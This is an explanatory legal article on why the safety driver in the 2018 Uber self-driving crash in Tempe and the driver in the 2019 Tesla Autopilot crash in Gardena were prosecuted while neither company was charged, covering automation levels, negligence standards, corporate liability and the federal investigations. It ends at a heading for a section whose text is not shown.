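# Criminal prosecutions after deaths involving automated cars: the Uber Tempe and Tesla Autopilot cases

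## Who can be charged when a car that partly drives itself kills someone?

Two fatal crashes led to the best-known American prosecutions of people who were supervising a car's automation. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel, pleaded guilty to endangerment. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. Both defendants received probation, and prosecutors charged neither Uber nor Tesla.

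### What the cars did and what the humans had to do

Engineers and regulators usually describe a car's automation with the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does when engaged | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most, warnings or momentary braking | Drives |
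| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and remains the driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | All of the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over when an alert sounds |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | All of the driving, in limited conditions, including a safe stop | Need not supervise in those conditions |
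| 5 | Full Driving Automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | Need not supervise |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its level depends on its design, not on how a particular owner behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. When reporters asked about the Gardena charges, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, said that no car on sale could drive itself and that every state's law holds human drivers responsible for operating their vehicles.

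Uber's system did more. The fullest account is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On routes that Uber had mapped in advance, the system changed lanes, overtook slower vehicles, turned, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs. By design it came closest to Level 4, although the scale is meant to describe a system's intended function and is awkward to apply to a prototype.

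The Uber car was an automated driving system under test, and the system's designers treated its safety driver as the main safeguard in emergencies. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the system, hover with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. She had to be about as watchful as a person using Autopilot, even though the Uber system did more of the driving. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (Krisher and Dazio, 2022) calls the car a "fully autonomous vehicle", a description that was common in the press but is misleading because it leaves out the safety driver's job.

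People are bad at supervising machines that nearly always work. Their attention declines, an effect called automation complacency. The NTSB cited evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

For the homicide offences at issue in both states, the prosecution must prove conduct, causation and a mental state, each beyond a reasonable doubt.

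Criminal conduct can be harder to identify when the defendant's task was to watch. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, conduct can be an act or an omission, but an omission counts only if the law imposed a duty to act. In *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010), a case about deaths in a sewage tank, the Arizona Court of Appeals relied on an earlier ruling that this duty may come from a statute other than the homicide statute, from the common law or from a contract. A prosecutor could therefore point to the duties a safety driver took on with the job, or could treat looking away from the road as an act.

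More than one party can legally cause the same death. In Arizona, a defendant caused a death only if it would not have happened without their conduct and no unforeseeable and extraordinary event broke the chain between the two. In California, the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 592. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter (Pen. Code, § 192(c)(1))* (2025), allows for several causes of one death and requires only that the defendant's conduct be a "substantial factor", meaning more than a trivial or remote one. Neither the person at the wheel nor the company is cleared just because a software fault and that person's inattention both contributed to the death.

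The offences differ most in the mental state they require. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification*, negligent homicide means causing another person's death with criminal negligence. The defendant must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the failure must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the situation. The offence is a class 4 felony, on a scale from class 1, the most serious, to class 6. A defendant who was aware of the risk and consciously disregarded it was reckless, and recklessly causing a death is manslaughter under Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-1103. Manslaughter; classification* (2023). Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-202. Construction*, proof of recklessness also satisfies a requirement of criminal negligence, so a defendant charged with negligent homicide can still be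 convicted of it if the evidence shows recklessness.

Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, even if no one is hurt. It is a class 6 felony if the risk was of death and a misdemeanor otherwise. Endangerment requires a worse state of mind than negligent homicide but ranks below it, because the prosecutor need not show that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment.

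California has an offence specific to drivers. Under the California Penal Code's *Section 192* (2024), subdivision (c)(1), the defendant must have been driving and must have either committed an unlawful act short of a felony, such as running a red light, or unlawfully performed a lawful act that might cause death. The defendant must also have acted with gross negligence, and a death must have followed. Gross negligence means acting in a way that creates a high risk of death or great bodily injury, when a reasonable person would have known of that risk. The model jury instruction uses the word "reckless", which can be confused with Arizona's term, but the California Supreme Court's *People v. Bennett* established that the test is objective. The prosecutor need not prove that the driver saw the danger, so California's gross negligence is closer to Arizona's criminal negligence than to its recklessness.

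Without gross negligence, the California offence drops to a misdemeanor, which has its own jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 593. Misdemeanor Vehicular Manslaughter (Pen. Code, § 192(c)(2))* (2025). The code now lists street racing, taking part in a "sideshow" of car stunts, and driving faster than 100 mph as examples of what may amount to gross negligence. The California Legislature added these examples through *Vehicular manslaughter* (2022), after the Gardena crash. Misuse of driver assistance is not on the list, so a jury would have to judge it by the general test for gross negligence.

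Suppose a driver looks at her phone on a city street and kills a pedestrian. If she glanced down for a second when the screen lit up, that is probably ordinary negligence, which is enough for a civil suit and, in California, possibly for the misdemeanor. If she typed messages for half a minute at 45 mph and never considered that someone might step out, a jury could find gross negligence in California or criminal negligence in Arizona. If she had just swerved to miss a cyclist, told her passenger that she would kill somebody one day, and then picked the phone up again, she was reckless, because she knew the risk and took it anyway.

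A dashboard camera might record the same half-minute of typing in the second and third versions. They differ in what she knew. Evidence of what a person supervising automation knew can include training records, written rules and warnings from the car. Automation complacency weakens a case for recklessness, because someone who has sat through hundreds of uneventful miles may honestly have stopped expecting trouble. It is a poor defence to criminal negligence, since failing to perceive the risk is the offence, unless the jury accepts that a reasonable person in the same seat would also have stopped paying attention.

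### How a company commits a crime

Arizona's criminal code includes corporations in its definition of a "person", and in *Far West* the Arizona Court of Appeals rejected the argument that only human beings can commit crimes such as manslaughter. It is harder to decide whose conduct counts as the company's. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company commits an offence if the offence consists of failing to perform a specific duty that the law imposes. It also commits one if its directors, or a "high managerial agent" acting within the scope of the job, engaged in the criminal conduct on its behalf, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with comparable authority over company policy.

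An ordinary employee's conduct on a company's behalf makes the company guilty only of misdemeanors, petty offences, and offences whose own statutes impose liability on enterprises. Negligent homicide is a felony, and its statute imposes no such liability. A safety driver's inattention, however gross, therefore does not on its own make her employer guilty of homicide.

Prosecutors won a corporate homicide case in *Far West*. In 2001 a worker named James Gamble climbed into an underground sewage tank in Yuma, passed out in the gas and died, as did a subcontractor's employee who went in after him. The company's president, Brent Weidman, and the supervisor of its sewage division, Rex Noll, both knew that such tanks could contain lethal gas. Six months earlier a consultant had told them that they needed entry procedures, training and safety equipment. They provided none of these. They agreed between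 themselves on a rule against entering a "dirty hole" but never told the crew about it. The jury acquitted the company of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide, aggravated assault, endangerment and a safety violation. The trial judge had instructed jurors that the crew's foreperson was not a high managerial agent, so the case against the company depended on Weidman and Noll.

The company received probation and had to pay $1,770,000 in fines and penalties. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Fines against enterprises* (2026) caps the fine on an enterprise at $1 million for a felony, unless a special provision applies. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Weidman* upheld Weidman's own convictions for negligent homicide and endangerment. Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *13-306. Criminal liability of an individual for conduct of an enterprise* (2023), people who commit an offence on a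 company's behalf are as liable as if they had acted for themselves.

This law is harder to apply when a death results from many employees' design and staffing decisions. One team may set the conditions in which the software brakes, another may choose which backup systems to keep, and a manager may decide how many people ride in each car. Each choice can look defensible to the person who makes it, even if the combination is dangerous. Section 13-305 has no provision for combining what several employees each partly knew into one guilty mind. For negligent homicide, the prosecutor will usually need to show that a director or senior manager's own failure was a gross deviation from reasonable care, and must then trace the death back to that failure through everyone else's work. By contrast, the case against an inattentive driver involves one person, whose lapse lasted a few seconds, may be on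 video, and came immediately before the death.

Far West's managers had also ignored detailed federal rules on entering confined spaces, so jurors could judge their conduct by those rules. Few comparable rules covered automated driving. The NTSB found in 2019 that automated driving systems had no federal safety standards and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests.

A company can still be prosecuted. Criminal negligence does not require that a manager knew of the danger, and "recklessly tolerated" covers a senior person who knowingly lets a dangerous practice continue. Far West also argued that its foreperson had broken the chain of causation by switching on the pumps that sent sewage into the tank. The court disagreed because such a mistake by an untrained worker was entirely foreseeable. A prosecutor could likewise argue that a safety driver's inattention was foreseeable,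 because so much research had predicted it.

California's vehicular offence presents a more basic obstacle because it applies only to a defendant who was driving. Involuntary manslaughter, under subdivision (b) of the same section, covers lawful but dangerous acts done without due caution, but excludes acts committed in driving a vehicle. A homicide charge against a carmaker would presumably have to rest on how it designed or sold the car.

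### Civil suits and crash investigations

A company that no prosecutor charges may still have to pay damages in a civil suit, where the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Employers are commonly liable for what their employees do at work, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if no one had a guilty mind. Krisher and Dazio reported that the families of the two people who died in Gardena sued both Riad and Tesla, alleging that he was negligent and that the car was defective.

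Civil fault and crime differ partly in degree, and the legal terms vary by state. When Far West argued that its conduct could at most support a civil claim, the court answered that it had gone well beyond "even gross negligence", according to the Arizona Attorney General (2010). In California, gross negligence is the threshold for the more serious form of vehicular manslaughter.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and under its regulations it does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Its "probable cause" is an explanation of why a crash happened, whereas in criminal procedure the term means sufficient grounds for an arrest or a charge. After the Tempe crash, the board cited the operator's distraction, Uber's safety culture and a state agency's weak oversight in one finding, without considering whether any of these amounted to an offence. Federal law also bars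 the use of the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident.

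## Why was Uber's safety driver prosecuted and Uber not?

The prosecutor who cleared Uber announced her decision in a one-page letter in March 2019 and gave no reasons. Federal investigators published their findings on the company's part in the crash eight months later. Vasquez, the safety driver, eventually pleaded guilty to a less serious offence than the one charged, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. The evidence about both is unusually detailed because the car logged what its sensors detected and a camera filmed where Vasquez was looking.

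### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, in the right-hand lane. Elaine Herzberg was crossing from the left, pushing a bicycle, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the system classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
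|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
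| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal it assigned to objects of that kind. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Because it kept reclassifying Herzberg, it repeatedly lost the history of her movement and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane until she was already partly in it.

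The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross where she did, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could have recognized that she was crossing only if it had kept the same classification for her while tracking her movement.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, the car could no longer steer around her, and the system registered an emergency. That triggered action suppression, a one-second delay before any emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would send the car into extreme manoeuvres. Vasquez got no alert when the delay began, but one sounded when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact,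 as the system started to plan a gradual slowdown. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Could braking have prevented the crash?

A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. When the system registered the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 m/s. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 m, to stop. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g at most on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 m, just short of the point of impact, but real brakes take time to reach full force.

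Braking at a steady 7 m/s² over those 22 m would still have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber had designed the system to slow the car only gradually if the permitted braking could not avoid a collision altogether. Uber also let braking increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Under that limit, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the one-second delay. The system had already lost most of its chance to brake in time during the four seconds when it was tracking her without predicting that she would cross.

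A person watching the road would have had much more room to stop. The car was about 107 m from Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and nothing blocked the view. Hard braking would have taken about 22 m, leaving some 85 m, or a little over four seconds, to notice her and press the pedal. That is the most generous estimate, because the car was then coming out of a curve beneath an overpass, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have spotted her yet. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, 74 m away, and she would have been within a driver's normal field of attention.

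The NTSB calculated that from there a driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, put the figure at 1.8 seconds in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* and argued that the crash might have happened anyway. Both calculations subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining. This is slightly too strict, because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. Calculating from distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds.

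The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. But Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reported that the police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

### What Vasquez did and what Uber did

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone was streaming a talent show, *The Voice*, from 9:16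 until 9:59.

Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel and had trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired or impaired.

Uber had removed several safeguards against this kind of lapse. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other logging events on a laptop. Uber then moved the logging to a tablet on the dashboard and left one person to do both jobs, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a second pair of eyes and a reminder to stay alert, and gave the remaining operator a new reason to look away from the road. Some staff told Wired they had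 heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though the company denied that cost was a factor. Two operators whom Uber had fired for taking photos on the job said they would never have done it with a colleague in the car.

The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, it slowed enough for her to walk clear without having to stop before reaching her. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.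 But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a physical test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

Uber could catch distracted operators because a camera filmed every one of them, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers therefore knew that operators were looking at their phones, but they had checked too seldom to know how many.

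Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, emailed a warning to executives and company lawyers. According to Wired, he complained that some operators seemed poorly trained, asked for a second operator in every car, and argued that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety.

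In November 2019 the NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez failing to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company than that order suggests, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

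Uber's later changes show that it could have taken many of these precautions earlier. When it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had moved its own radar to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had also removed action suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, and rewritten the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m and braked in time to avoid her.

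### How Uber was cleared

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for an amount the daughter said was in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. The settlements ended the family's civil claims against the company but did not resolve the question of criminal liability.

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a conflict of interest because they had previously worked with Uber. They passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, for a charging decision. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that after a "very thorough review" her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not say which offences she had considered or which element of an offence she thought was missing. Her decision about Uber removed the conflict, so she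 returned the case to Maricopa County's prosecutors to decide whether to charge anyone else.

Polk also thought that the video of the crash probably did not show events accurately, and she recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The footage is very dark, and soon after the crash Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had said that it would have been difficult for any driver, human or automated, to avoid a woman who came "from the shadows". But NTSB investigators who went to the road at the same hour could see considerably better than the video suggests, which strengthened the case against Vasquez.

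Any explanation of why Polk cleared the company is conjecture. Michael Piccarreta, an Arizona defence lawyer, reviewed the case for a Wired article that Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* reprints with notes. He described Uber as "one step removed" from the death and thought it could readily defend itself because it had put a person in the car to prevent crashes. He thought the case would be different for a company that sent cars out knowing what would happen and not caring. Arizona law would also have made prosecution harder, because a company's guilt for a felony such as negligent homicide usually depends on the conduct of a director or senior manager.

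A prosecutor could have answered the first point with Uber's own records. Uber had caught 18 operators on their phones, so it knew that the person in the car was an unreliable safeguard, yet it then relied on a single operator. Miller had also emailed executives about a similar concern. However, no law required a second operator or working emergency braking, and Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's system. A jury might well have found that these decisions were not a gross departure from reasonable care. That risk would have made the case hard to win, but it does not mean there was "no basis" for one.

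The timing also helped Uber. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's oversight of operators eight months after Polk's letter. By then Maricopa County had the case back, but only because Uber was no longer a suspect. Reopening the question of the company's guilt would presumably have revived the county prosecutors' conflict of interest.

### The case against Vasquez

In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, which carried four to eight years in prison. Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected to charging only the person behind the wheel. Arizona itself had argued in civil court that Uber was legally responsible for its employee. The state was defending a negligence suit by Herzberg's daughter, which the court later dismissed.

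In 2021 Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. Their main factual claim was that Vasquez had been listening to *The Voice*, which they said Uber allowed, and not watching it. She had two phones with her, and the show was streaming on her personal phone, which was in a gold case. In the police's description of the video, she takes out a phone in a black case at the start of the shift. The lawyers said this was her work phone, which had no Hulu app, and that she placed it by her right knee, where she kept looking. They said the video shows her reaching towards the passenger seat for the gold phone after the crash. They argued that she had been reading work messages on Slack, a chat application that Uber required operators to monitor as they drove.

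This account conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB a month after the crash. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Two lawyers were with her at that interview, one paid by Uber and one representing Uber. Their presence may have made her reluctant to blame her employer's demands, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Several former employees also told Wired that solo operators were supposed to check Slack only on breaks or after pulling over.

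If the defence was right about the phones, then the police and the NTSB were wrong about what distracted the driver, and Uber looks worse, because she was looking away from the road to do her job. Either way, she was not watching the road for a third of the drive, so the defence account mainly affects how much she was to blame for that. A jury would be much more likely to forgive an employee for reading messages her employer expected her to read than for watching television.

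The lawyers also complained about prosecutors' failure to tell the grand jury that Uber had removed the second operator, that Volvo's automatic braking was off, and that the software did not allow for jaywalkers. Nor had jurors heard about a 48-minute call in which an Uber technical manager warned the lead detective that the company had ignored risks and would not be fully forthcoming. Arizona law requires prosecutors to give a grand jury "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence weighty enough to deter it from finding probable cause. But much of this material incriminated Uber without clearing Vasquez, since a death can have more than one legal cause.

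Vasquez's lawyers had a more promising argument about the standard of care. They said that prosecutors had invited the grand jury to compare her with the driver of an ordinary car, when the proper comparison was with someone supervising an automated one. The NTSB had called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and the lawyers argued that typical behaviour cannot be a gross departure from reasonable care. That goes too far, because a common lapse can still be seriously careless. Flavio Beltran, an operator Uber had dismissed for taking a photo, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. Even so, a jury that had heard the research on complacency might have judged her less harshly than one that pictured an ordinary driver on her phone.

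In February 2022 the court refused to order a new grand jury, and the case moved towards trial. In July 2023, before any trial began, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, as Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* reported, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

By pleading guilty, Vasquez admitted recklessness, but prosecutors no longer had to prove that she had caused a death. The plea spared her the risk of four to eight years in prison. It also meant that no jury decided which phone she had been looking at, or how much care to reasonably expect of someone left alone to supervise Uber's car.

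## Why have drivers using Tesla's systems been prosecuted and Tesla not?

Kevin Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter in Los Angeles County a month before Vasquez pleaded guilty in Arizona. Unlike Vasquez, who had been testing a prototype for her employer, Riad was a motorist using a feature that Tesla sold to the public with instructions that the user remained the driver. Prosecutors therefore had a more familiar kind of case against him and no obvious way to charge the company.

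### The Gardena crash and the plea

Early on 29 December 2019, Riad was driving a Tesla Model S west on the 91 freeway. The freeway ends in Gardena, where it becomes Artesia Boulevard, an ordinary street with traffic lights. The Tesla continued at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic turning left at Vermont Avenue. The Civic's occupants, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, died at the scene. Riad and his passenger were not seriously hurt.

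Prosecutors charged Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The charges came to light three months later, and Krisher and Dazio reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using partial automation. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) confirmed that it was in use.

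In May 2022 a judge held a preliminary hearing to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. The main witness on Riad's driving was Eloy Rubio-Blanco, a Tesla engineer who had examined the car's data. According to Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case*, he testified that Riad had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash and set its speed to 77 mph, then 78, then 75. He saw no sign that Riad had braked or steered before the impact. The Business Journal (2022) reported that Riad had not touched the brakes for six minutes. Sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, so the car gave him no warning.

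Autopilot held the speed Riad had chosen, as it was meant to do when there was no slower car ahead. In one of the civil claims against Tesla, Alcazar Lopez's family alleged that the car had "suddenly and unintentionally accelerated". If Tesla's data are right, it had not, because it was set to 75 mph and travelling at 74.

The evidence that the light was red was weaker. A police officer, Melissa Podany, relied on a witness and on security footage from a gas station, which showed three cars turning left ahead of the Civic. Riad's lawyer, Arthur Barens, said his copy was a video of a video and too blurry to be useful. He also argued that if nobody had been hurt, the police would have given Riad a ticket. That is probably true, but gross negligence depends on how much danger a driver creates, and very dangerous driving often ends without a crash. An officer testified that several signs near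 the end of the freeway had warned drivers to slow down. The judge sent the case to trial.

Two months before the hearing, the law professor Mark Geistfeld called the charges surprising in NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution*. He explained that American prosecutors seldom bring criminal cases over crashes unless the driver was drunk, and Riad was sober. Geistfeld thought the case would be a sharp break with the past if it rested only on Riad relying on Autopilot when he should have taken over. But the evidence at the hearing went beyond that, and prosecutors could have brought much the same case against someone who had left ordinary cruise control on at 75 mph and driven off the end of a freeway.

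On 22 June 2023 Riad pleaded no contest to both counts, including gross negligence, so the case never went to a jury. He had faced more than seven years in prison. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reported that he instead received two years' probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work for the state transport department or a similar body, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme. In December 2023 a judge ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution.

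Alcazar Lopez's estranged wife, Lorena Ochoa, had wanted Riad to go to prison and thought Tesla had also got off too lightly. She said of Tesla in Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure*, "They make cars that they know cause accidents, and they don't care." The district attorney's office defended the plea deal as based on all the evidence.

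### Why using Autopilot was not a defence

Legally, Riad was still the driver while Autopilot steered. Police had applied the same idea in May 2021, when they arrested a California man who was riding in the back seat of his Tesla as it moved down a freeway. Tesla takes the same view in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which states that with the steering feature engaged "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their attention on the road and hands on the wheel.

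Autopilot could still have mattered at a trial, because jurors would have had to decide what a reasonable person in Riad's position would have known. His lawyers could have argued that the system had steered for 20 minutes without trouble and never told him to pay more attention. Prosecutors would have pointed to the road signs and Tesla's instructions. Geistfeld distinguished complacency, which he considered a natural reaction to having too little to do, from overreliance, where a driver trusts the car to cope. A driver who relied on the car despite clear warnings looks more blameworthy than one whose mind had wandered, but overreliance is also the mistake that a carmaker's advertising is most likely to encourage.

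Vehicular manslaughter applies only to drivers, so prosecutors would have needed a different charge against Tesla. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher and Dazio that Tesla could be "criminally, civilly or morally culpable" if it had put a dangerous technology on the road. The district attorney's office declined to discuss the case with them, so we have to infer why it charged only Riad. The simplest explanation is that it had a complete case against him, while a case against Tesla would have been novel.

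### The evidence against Tesla

Much of the material for that novel case is now in NHTSA's files. The agency began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, and closed the main investigation in April 2024. The agency concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that this gap had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

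Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing for 109 of them. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. Investigators could check the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

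These figures show that many drivers were not watching the road, and NHTSA criticized Tesla because its checks did so little to stop them. Drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's own test for paying attention, just as Riad had a hand on the wheel and got no warning. Checking for a hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking. Ford and General Motors, by contrast, used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching the road and switched their systems off if warnings failed, Carrier Management noted in 2023.

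NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers of Level 2 systems and called it an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on driver attention with a system that could be used so freely. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to steer and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Rival systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers used words such as "assist" and "team".

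The most relevant problem in Gardena was where drivers could use Autopilot. According to Tesla's recall report, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was designed for controlled-access highways unless it was working with a separate feature for city streets. But Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere, and Riad's car kept going when the highway ended. Ford and General Motors mostly confined their systems to controlled-access highways.

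Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. It conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Tesla's software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

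News of the recall broke on the day of Riad's restitution hearing. Donald Slavik, the lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, said in Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* that the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways. Tesla's description of the recall update lists no such limit. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update worked, after learning of 20 crashes in cars that might have had it. Part of the update applied only if owners opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

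A prosecutor could use this material to argue that misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable and that Tesla had inexpensive ways to reduce it, but it would not be enough for a conviction. NHTSA was deciding whether the cars had a safety defect, which does not require gross negligence, and it did not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash compared with others. Its finding that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes also helps the case against drivers. NHTSA reached its conclusions only after Riad had been sentenced.

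### What a civil jury decided

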